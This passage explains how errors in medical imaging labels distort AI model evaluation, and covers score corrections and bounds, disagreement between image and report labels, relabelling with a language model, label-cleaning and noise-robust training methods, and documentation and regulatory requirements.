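Developers can tell that something is wrong when a corrected score is impossible, but a wrong score can also look plausible. In the example where the labels and the model miss the same 20 cancers, the corrected sensitivity is still 100%, even if the developer knows that the labels miss 20% of cancers. If the model raises no false alarms, its corrected specificity is 102%, which is impossible. But if it also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, its corrected specificity is a believable 92%.

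Umemneku Chikere and colleagues recommend considering other methods, such as latent class models, when errors are shared or prevalence is extreme. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) is a simulation study of latent class models that can allow for some dependence between tests.

### Finding the range of possible scores

A developer who does not want to assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors can calculate the best and worst cases for the corrected score. The method used in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) requires the labels' error rates but allows any amount of overlap between the two sets of errors.

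In the example of 10,000 images, 1,000 patients have the finding, and the labels miss 100 of them and wrongly include 450 others. The model flagged 855 of the images with a positive label. In the worst case, these include all 450 wrongly labeled images, so only 405 show the finding, and the model flagged none of the 100 missed patients. Its sensitivity is then 40.5%. In the best case, all 855 show the finding and the model also flagged all 100 missed patients, for a sensitivity of 95.5%. The specificity is between 84.5% and 90.6%.

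The range is wide because its extremes allow for unlikely coincidences, but it still shows how much the corrected figure of 90% depends on the assumption that errors are unrelated.

Obradović and Ziegler apply the method to the study of CT and swabs in 1,014 patients with suspected COVID-19. Measured against the swabs, CT had an apparent sensitivity of 96.5% and specificity of 25.6%, and the study recommended it as a main tool for detecting the disease in epidemic areas. Obradović and Ziegler assume that the swabs had a sensitivity of 90% and never gave false positives. CT's true sensitivity could then be anywhere from 87% to 97%, and its true specificity from 11% to 30%.

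That range includes values at which CT would be useless as a test. CT was positive in 88% of all the patients, and the data are consistent with a rate of 88% in both infected and uninfected people. A doctor who put the chance of infection at 50% before the scan could conclude only that it was between 49% and 58% after a positive result, or between 9% and 54% after a negative one. Obradović and Ziegler call this dilation, because the range of possible probabilities widens around the original estimate whatever the result.

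The pessimistic end of the range is doubtful because it requires CT to have been negative in every infected patient whose swab missed the infection, and CT was positive in 75% of patients with negative swabs. But the example shows that an apparent sensitivity of 96.5% is weak evidence by itself. Obradović and Ziegler also note that regulators and health agencies have set minimum apparent scores for COVID-19 tests, such as 80% sensitivity against a laboratory swab test. They construct a test that meets these minimums and may still be useless, although about 98% of the people tested would have to be infected.

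The best way to narrow the range is to score the model against a sample of images that experts have re-read. An audit already provides the experts' answers, so the developer can look up the model's answers for the same images. Suppose that experts re-read all 80 positives in the cancer example and a random 230 of the 920 negatives. They would find about five of the 20 missed cancers, and the developer would see that the model had missed those five too. Because the experts re-read a quarter of the negatives, each of the five represents four patients, and the estimated sensitivity is 80 / 100. This method needs no assumption about errors shared by the model and the old labels, but the 95% interval is wide (about 64% to 90%), and the estimate leaves out any cancer that the experts also miss.

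### When labels from images and reports give different rankings

All of these corrections assume that the labels imperfectly record one agreed target condition. Fytas and colleagues show how badly this assumption can fail for chest radiographs. Two consultant radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 examinations from the images alone and, separately, from the reports alone. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images.

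Across 12 findings, 469 of 794 positive image labels (59%) were negative in the report labels. These negatives apparently include findings that the report did not mention. Of 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the image. For atelectasis, 123 of 165 positive image labels (75%) had no matching positive report label. For consolidation, 93 of 148 positive report labels (63%) had no matching positive image label.

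With uncertain labels excluded, these counts imply that a model that reproduced the image labels exactly would have an apparent sensitivity of at most 57% against the reports. A model that reproduced the report labels exactly would reach at most 41% against the image labels. Neither figure can be treated as an error rate and corrected with a formula, because the clinical context gives radiologists good reasons to choose some labels differently.

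Close agreement between people reading the same reports does not show that the report labels match the image labels. The two radiologists' report labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.94 for the four main findings. Agreement was highest for consolidation, yet the kappa between report and image labels for consolidation was only about 0.22. For pleural effusion, it was about 0.55.

The models that Fytas and colleagues tested scored higher on average against image labels than against report labels, even though nearly all of them had learned from reports. The average AUC for lung opacity was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.73 to 0.74 against the report labels. For consolidation, the averages were 0.77 and 0.71. A likely reason is that reports contain information, such as the patient's history, that no model can find in the image.

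The models also ranked differently on the report labels and the image labels. For atelectasis, the top model on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels, and the top model on the image labels ranked fourth on the report labels. For consolidation, the top model on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. The rankings for effusion were much more stable, with a correlation of about 0.96.

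The correlation of about 0.21 for atelectasis, with an uncertainty of about 0.22 either way, applies only to the models that combine image and text and had extra training on Cambridge data. Across all the models, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.87, probably because weak models did badly against either set of labels. The models in the smaller group had such similar scores that their order might have changed with a different sample of 650 patients, even with the same type of label. The low correlation is a good reason not to choose among these models on a single ranking, but it does not show that any of them is much better at one task than the other.

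Fytas and colleagues also compared ways of combining the two radiologists' image labels without the senior radiologist. If a finding counted as positive when either reader marked it, the labels agreed closely with the senior radiologist's decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90 for both atelectasis and consolidation. If both readers had to mark it, kappa was 0.21 for atelectasis and 0.57 for consolidation. When the two disagreed, the senior radiologist must usually have sided with the reader who marked the finding, which another expert might not do.

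The Dawid-Skene method scored only 0.23 and 0.60. Two readers provide too little information for it, because even with a yes-or-no label it must estimate five unknown quantities from three independent counts. A neural network trained on the senior radiologist's decisions matched them perfectly for atelectasis, but it may not do so with new readers.

They then used the "either reader" rule on 735 MIMIC-CXR radiographs and compared the result with labels from each section of the reports.

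| Finding | Kappa, image and Findings section | Kappa, image and Impression section |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Lung opacity | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Atelectasis | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Consolidation | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Labels from the two sections of the same report also disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.31, and the models' ranking depended on which section was used. Developers who score a model against report labels should therefore name the section.

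### Deciding whether the model or the label is right

In the example of 10,000 images, when the model and the label disagree, whichever is negative is usually right. The model flagged 945 images with a negative label, and only 90 of them (10%) show the finding. It did not flag 495 images with a positive label, and 405 of those (82%) do not show the finding. The labels are more accurate than the model overall, but the finding is uncommon enough that "absent" is the better guess in both cases.

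These percentages hold only if errors are unrelated. Resolving a particular disagreement between the model and the label requires evidence. Experts can re-read the image as they would in an audit, without knowing which answer came from the model and with some undisputed images mixed in.

For some findings, a measurement can help determine whether the model or the label is wrong. *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels* (Li, Dere and colleagues, 2025) compared the width of the heart relative to the chest on 246,904 radiographs with cardiomegaly labels that two programs had taken from the reports. When a model reports an enlarged heart but the label is negative, the radiologist may have left the finding out of the report if the ratio is well above the usual limit of 0.5. But the heart also looks wide when a patient has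 not breathed in fully, which could make both the model and the measurement wrong. A heart ultrasound would not have this problem.

Follow-up can show whether a model's apparent false alarms, as a group, are related to disease. If they were all unrelated, the flagged patients would be no more likely than others with negative labels to be diagnosed later. Hovda and colleagues analysed Norwegian mammography data that allow this comparison. At the threshold that flagged 3% of examinations, the AI system flagged roughly 25,600 without a screen-detected cancer. Of these, 344 (1.3%) preceded an interval cancer, compared with about 0.15% of unflagged examinations without a screen-detected cancer.

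The flagged women were therefore about nine times as likely to have an interval cancer, so the system had detected a real sign of risk that the screening labels did not record. But almost 99% of these flags were not followed by a cancer diagnosis within two years. Relabeling all the flagged cases as positive would have corrected 344 errors and introduced about 25,000 new ones.

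## Repairing labels and documenting what remains

An audit usually finds more wrong labels than a developer can afford to have experts correct, so the order of repair matters. Clarifying the label definitions comes first, because experts working from an unclear definition only replace one set of inconsistent labels with another. The test set comes next, because it is small enough to re-read in full and without reliable test labels nobody can tell whether repairing the training data helped. The rest of the budget can go to the training labels whose errors do the most harm.

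### Settling the definitions

In June 2026, Yamagishi's team had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 CT-RATE reports and compared the results with the dataset's existing labels. The two sets agreed on 96.4% of 439,812 labels, with a kappa of 0.88. For lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), they agreed on only 79.4%, with a kappa of 0.31. This finding, one of 18, accounted for about 5,000 of the roughly 15,800 disagreements.

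The label had no clear definition, which was part of the problem. Some reports labelled positive mentioned only lymph nodes a few millimetres across, which most people have. GPT-5.4 called these reports negative. Other disagreements involved the abbreviation "LAP", negated phrases, or sizes that couldn't be classified without a threshold. A rule such as "at least 10 mm across the short axis" would settle the reports that give a measurement, but the developer would still have to decide how to label "a few small nodes". Having radiologists re-read 5,000 scans before making these decisions would waste much of their time.

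Radiologists then checked samples of the disagreements against the report text. Excluding four cases in which the report supported both answers, they sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disagreements about lymphadenopathy (92%) and 72 of 97 about other findings (74%). The model's labels were better on the whole, but using them to replace every disputed label would introduce some errors. If the sample is typical, accepting GPT-5.4's answer in all 10,800 or so disagreements about the other findings would correct about 7,800 labels and make about 2,700 correct ones wrong. These estimates are rough because the team sampled equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, regardless of how common each direction was.

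A majority vote among three language models did slightly better than GPT-5.4 alone. On 100 randomly chosen reports that radiologists had labelled in full, the original labels had an average F1 of 0.938, GPT-5.4's had 0.951 and the vote's had 0.960. The rarer findings had few positive cases in such a small sample, so the order of the three is uncertain.

Nobody re-read the scans, so the study could not show whether the cleaned labels describe the patients correctly. GPT-5.4 was instructed to count a finding as absent if the report did not mention it, so it could not recover findings the radiologist had left out. The cleaning corrects misreadings of the reports and shows which definitions need improvement before anyone pays for image readings.

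### Correcting the test set

In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022) recommend cleaning the evaluation data to an acceptable level before cleaning the training data. In an experiment that shows why, they trained two models on everyday photographs and compared them on images of which 40% had a wrong label, with errors that depended on image content. They then had simulated readers relabel the most suspect images and compared the models again.

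| Labels used for the comparison | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| After relabelling 10% of the images | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| After relabelling 20% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| All correct | 69.9% | 65.8% |

On the uncorrected labels, a developer would have chosen model B, which is four percentage points worse. After 10% of the images were relabelled, the two models scored the same. After 20%, the better model scored higher, though by much less than the true gap. When the team used random errors instead, the better model scored higher even before any relabelling. A 40% error rate is high, but errors that depend on the image are normal in medical data.

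Relabelling only the suspect images can bias the test if one of the models being compared chooses them. Readers will then correct many of the labels that wrongly count against that model, while errors it shares with the labels go unnoticed, as in discrepant resolution. Bernhardt and colleagues advise choosing the images with a separate model trained only on the test set, although their own ranking model in this experiment was trained on the training set. For a test set of a few hundred images, it is simpler to have several experts read every image and adjudicate their disagreements.

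### Choosing which training labels to re-read

Re-reading a large training set in full is rarely possible, so developers use software to find suspect labels. In the invented audit, software flagged 900 of the 9,000 negative labels, and 24% of the flagged labels were wrong. Re-reading all 900 would correct about 216 labels and raise the labels' sensitivity from 75% to 95%. Re-reading 900 negatives chosen at random would correct about 27.

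Active label cleaning, the method of Bernhardt and colleagues, also considers how many readings each correction will take. A trained model gives each possible label a probability, and the method calculates a score:

score = −ln(probability of the recorded label) − entropy

The first term is large when the model thinks the recorded label is unlikely. The entropy, −Σ p ln p over all possible labels, is large when the model is undecided, which suggests a difficult image. These three invented radiographs all have the label "normal":

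| Normal | Pneumonia | Heart failure | First term | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 3.00 | 0.39 | 2.60 |
| 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 3.00 | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.11 | 0.39 | −0.29 |

The first two labels look equally wrong, but the first image is reviewed before the second because readers will probably agree on it sooner. Each image is then labeled by one reader at a time until one answer has more votes than any other, counting the old label as a vote. An obvious mistake takes two new readings, one to tie with the old label and one to outvote it, but a difficult image can take many more.

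For a yes-or-no label, both terms depend on a single probability, and subtracting one from the other does not change the order of the images at the top of the list, where the model favours the answer opposite to the label. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy term had little effect on chest radiographs, suspected that yes-or-no labels were the reason, and left it out of that simulation.

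The simulation used 26,684 images from ChestX-ray14 that radiologists had re-read for a competition, looking for shadows that suggested pneumonia. The radiologists found such a shadow in only 367 of the 808 images originally labelled "pneumonia" (45%) and in 556 of the 6,669 labelled "no finding" (8%). Bernhardt and colleagues treated these readings as correct and used the original labels to build a starting set in which 12.6% of labels were wrong. When an ordinary network ranked the images for re-reading, reaching 90% correct labels took a third of the readings that random selection needed. The largest saving reported across the paper's experiments was about fourfold.

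Real savings could well be smaller. The team had added about 1,250 of the 3,350 wrong labels by flipping labels at random, and random errors are the easiest for software to find. The readers were also simulated, so they could not get tired or be swayed by the old label.

A list ranked by suspicion also doesn't account for how much harm each error does. In the mammogram experiment, a small number of omissions did great harm because they were concentrated in one manufacturer's images. If an audit finds a similar concentration, the developer should move those images up the list, even if the software rates their labels as less suspect.

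Later work has applied the same idea to organ outlines. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, trained a program to predict an outline's Dice score from the image, the outline and the organ's name. When experts corrected the 20 CT scans with the lowest predicted scores, the resulting model did as well as one trained after correcting 30 random scans. That saves a third of the work, although the gain over correcting 20 random scans was only 0.7 points on the 100-point Dice scale. The paper also reports a 70% cut in quality-checking time per label, but this seems to be computing time, which fell from 0.20 to 0.06 seconds.

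### Training on the errors that remain

Some training methods are meant to tolerate wrong labels, so that a developer can leave part of the dataset uncorrected. They work in four main ways.

One group of methods estimates how often each class is mislabelled as another and corrects for it during training, much as the cut-off correction does with the rates a and b. Another group changes the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The usual penalty is −ln(probability of the recorded label), which has no upper limit. If the recorded label is wrong and the network gives it a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6, and if the probability falls to 0.01%, the penalty doubles to 9.2. Training can lower this penalty only by making the network learn the error. A robust loss limits how strongly wrong labels affect training. Symmetric cross-entropy, for example, adds a second penalty that is proportional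 to 1 minus the probability of the recorded label and hardly changes between those two cases.

Sample selection relies on networks tending to learn correct labels before wrong ones, which gives wrong labels larger penalties early in training. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects the images with the smallest penalties for the other to train on. The developer must set the share of images to keep, which requires an estimate of the error rate. Semi-supervised methods such as DivideMix also separate out the suspect images, but keep them and replace their labels with the network's own predictions.

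Ma and colleagues compared ten of these methods with ordinary training on seven medical datasets in their 2025 benchmark, LNMBench. The table gives the accuracy of one method from each group. The first three columns are for images of bowel tissue in nine classes, with artificial label errors that depended on the image. The last three are for two sets of retinal photographs (DRTiD and Kaggle DR+) and CheXpert, all with real labelling errors. The team always decided when to stop training using validation labels that also contained errors, as developers often have to.

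| Method | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.4% | 76.3% | 11.1% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 34.3% |
| Estimated error rates (VolMinNet) | 90.8% | 72.2% | 13.5% | 47.7% | 57.4% | 39.4% |
| Robust loss (symmetric cross-entropy) | 95.1% | 90.4% | 7.9% | 55.1% | 65.5% | 38.2% |
| Sample selection (co-teaching) | 90.3% | 89.6% | 17.3% | 36.9% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
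| Semi-supervised (DivideMix) | 92.9% | 88.4% | 11.5% | 52.7% | 67.4% | 33.6% |

Three of the four methods helped a great deal when half of the labels were wrong. Every method failed when 90% were wrong, which is unsurprising because a typical image was then more likely to have a particular wrong label than the right one.

The benefit largely disappeared with real label errors. On DRTiD, where community health workers supplied the training labels and experts the test labels, ordinary training beat all ten methods. On Kaggle DR+, the best of the ten was ahead by only 0.3 points. The larger gains on CheXpert are hard to trust because the test set was probably small. Many of the scores are multiples of 1/137, which suggests that only about 137 images remained after the team removed those with more than one finding. That would give each score a margin of error of about eight points.

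Ma and colleagues instead ranked the methods by average accuracy over the last five passes through the training data. By then, ordinary training had fallen to 46.4% on DRTiD, presumably because the network had memorised wrong labels, while the robust loss scored 56.0%. (They write that no method besides the robust loss beat ordinary training on DRTiD, but their results table shows three more that did.) Much of these methods' apparent advantage can therefore come from comparing them with a network that has trained for too long.

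Methods that select samples are particularly weak on rare diseases. Rare classes are hard for a network to learn, so even their correct labels have large penalties and look like errors. On a set of skin images with 20% wrong labels, co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled images of two of the seven conditions early in training and never recognised either. On DRTiD, a semi-supervised method called DISC classified almost nothing correctly except healthy eyes. Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each class its own selection threshold and making two other changes. This raised DISC's accuracy on DRTiD from 44.3% to 58.2%, still slightly below that of ordinary training.

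A developer should therefore start with ordinary training, stop it early based on validation labels that experts have checked, and adopt a noise-tolerant method only if it does better on the corrected test set. Pre-training on unlabelled images is also worth trying. In one of Bernhardt and colleagues' experiments on photographs, 30% of the training labels were wrong and an ordinary network reached an accuracy of 64.1%. Relabelling about a third of the training images raised this to at most 70.9%, while pre-training raised it to 78.7% without correcting any labels.

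### What the documentation should state

Later users can allow for the remaining errors only if they know about them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe how easily this information gets lost. CheXpert was first released without a datasheet, a standard description of how a dataset was made and what it is for. Some of its creators later wrote one, but the dataset does not link to it. Other researchers' corrections and warnings are usually in separate papers, which a new user may never find. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues have started a public database that links such papers to the datasets they concern. It began with 16 datasets and 24 follow-up works, but nobody is yet responsible for checking new contributions for accuracy.

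The table shows the minimum that a developer could write for each finding, using the invented audit and calling the finding pleural effusion.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Fluid visible on this radiograph, however little; fluid seen only on CT does not count |
| Source | Findings and Impression sections; report labeller and its version; "possible" counts as negative, no mention counts as negative |
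| Readers | Test set only: three chest radiologists, who saw the image but not the report or earlier films; a fourth settled disagreements |
| Error rates | Version 1.0, random audit: 20% of positive labels and 3% of negative labels wrong; separate figures for intensive care, wards and outpatients |
| Known gaps | No check against CT; too few patients under 18 to estimate an error rate |
| Changes | Version 1.1: experts re-read 900 flagged negatives and changed 216; the old labels remain in a separate column |

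The source entry needs this much detail because choices about uncertain and unmentioned findings can change thousands of labels, and those choices can't be recovered from the final ones and zeros. The entry on readers should include who they were and what they could see, and developers should release the individual readings if they can.

Every error rate and test score needs to be reported with the dataset's version number. In the example, repairing the 216 labels leaves about 54 missed cases among 8,784 negatives, so the share of negative labels that are wrong falls from 3% to 0.6%. If the test images came from this dataset, a perfect model would have an apparent specificity of 97% before the repair (version 1.0) and 99.4% after it (version 1.1). Someone comparing two papers that used different versions could wrongly attribute the higher specificity to a better model.

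This information should accompany the labels and also appear in the paper that introduces the dataset, unlike HISTAI's warning about its "Diagnosis" column.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

The most detailed requirements for imaging papers are in the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated with a panel of 72 contributors. Five of its 44 items concern the reference standard. Authors should define the standard in enough detail for others to reproduce it, including the instructions to annotators, and explain why they chose it and what errors and biases it may have. They should give the number and qualifications of the annotators and describe how they labelled the test set, including any software that took labels from reports, and how they measured and resolved disagreement. The update also discourages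 the term "ground truth" because it implies certainty that medical labels often lack.

CLAIM does not call for a measured error rate, either overall or for each finding and patient group. An author can satisfy the item on errors and biases with one sentence saying that report-derived labels may be imperfect. Nevertheless, of the 16 guidance documents that Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026) assessed in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, they recommended only CLAIM and three others without modifications.

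STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy studies in any branch of medicine. It was published on 15 September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's entry *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It extends STARD 2015, a checklist for diagnostic tests of all kinds. Under STARD 2015, authors should describe and justify the reference standard and say whether the people who applied it knew the result of the test under study. CLAIM's five items do not directly cover that last point.

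Authors do not always follow the checklists they cite. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers, of which only 12 (10%) included a completed CLAIM checklist. Another 70 mentioned following CLAIM without providing proof. The reviewers checked the authors' claims item by item and found that an average of 81% were valid. A statement of compliance is weak evidence, so readers who want to know how a paper got its labels need to look for the description itself.

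In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians provided the standard, it recommends that manufacturers also describe the clinicians' qualifications and how much their answers varied. These recommendations are not binding. An FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

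Article 10 of the EU AI Act is legally binding on manufacturers of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Manufacturers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, state what the data are supposed to measure, and look for biases and gaps. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, though the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. The article sets no maximum error rate, so a manufacturer has to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable for what the device does. A dated audit with error rates for each finding and patient group would support that argument better than a general statement that experts checked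 the labels.
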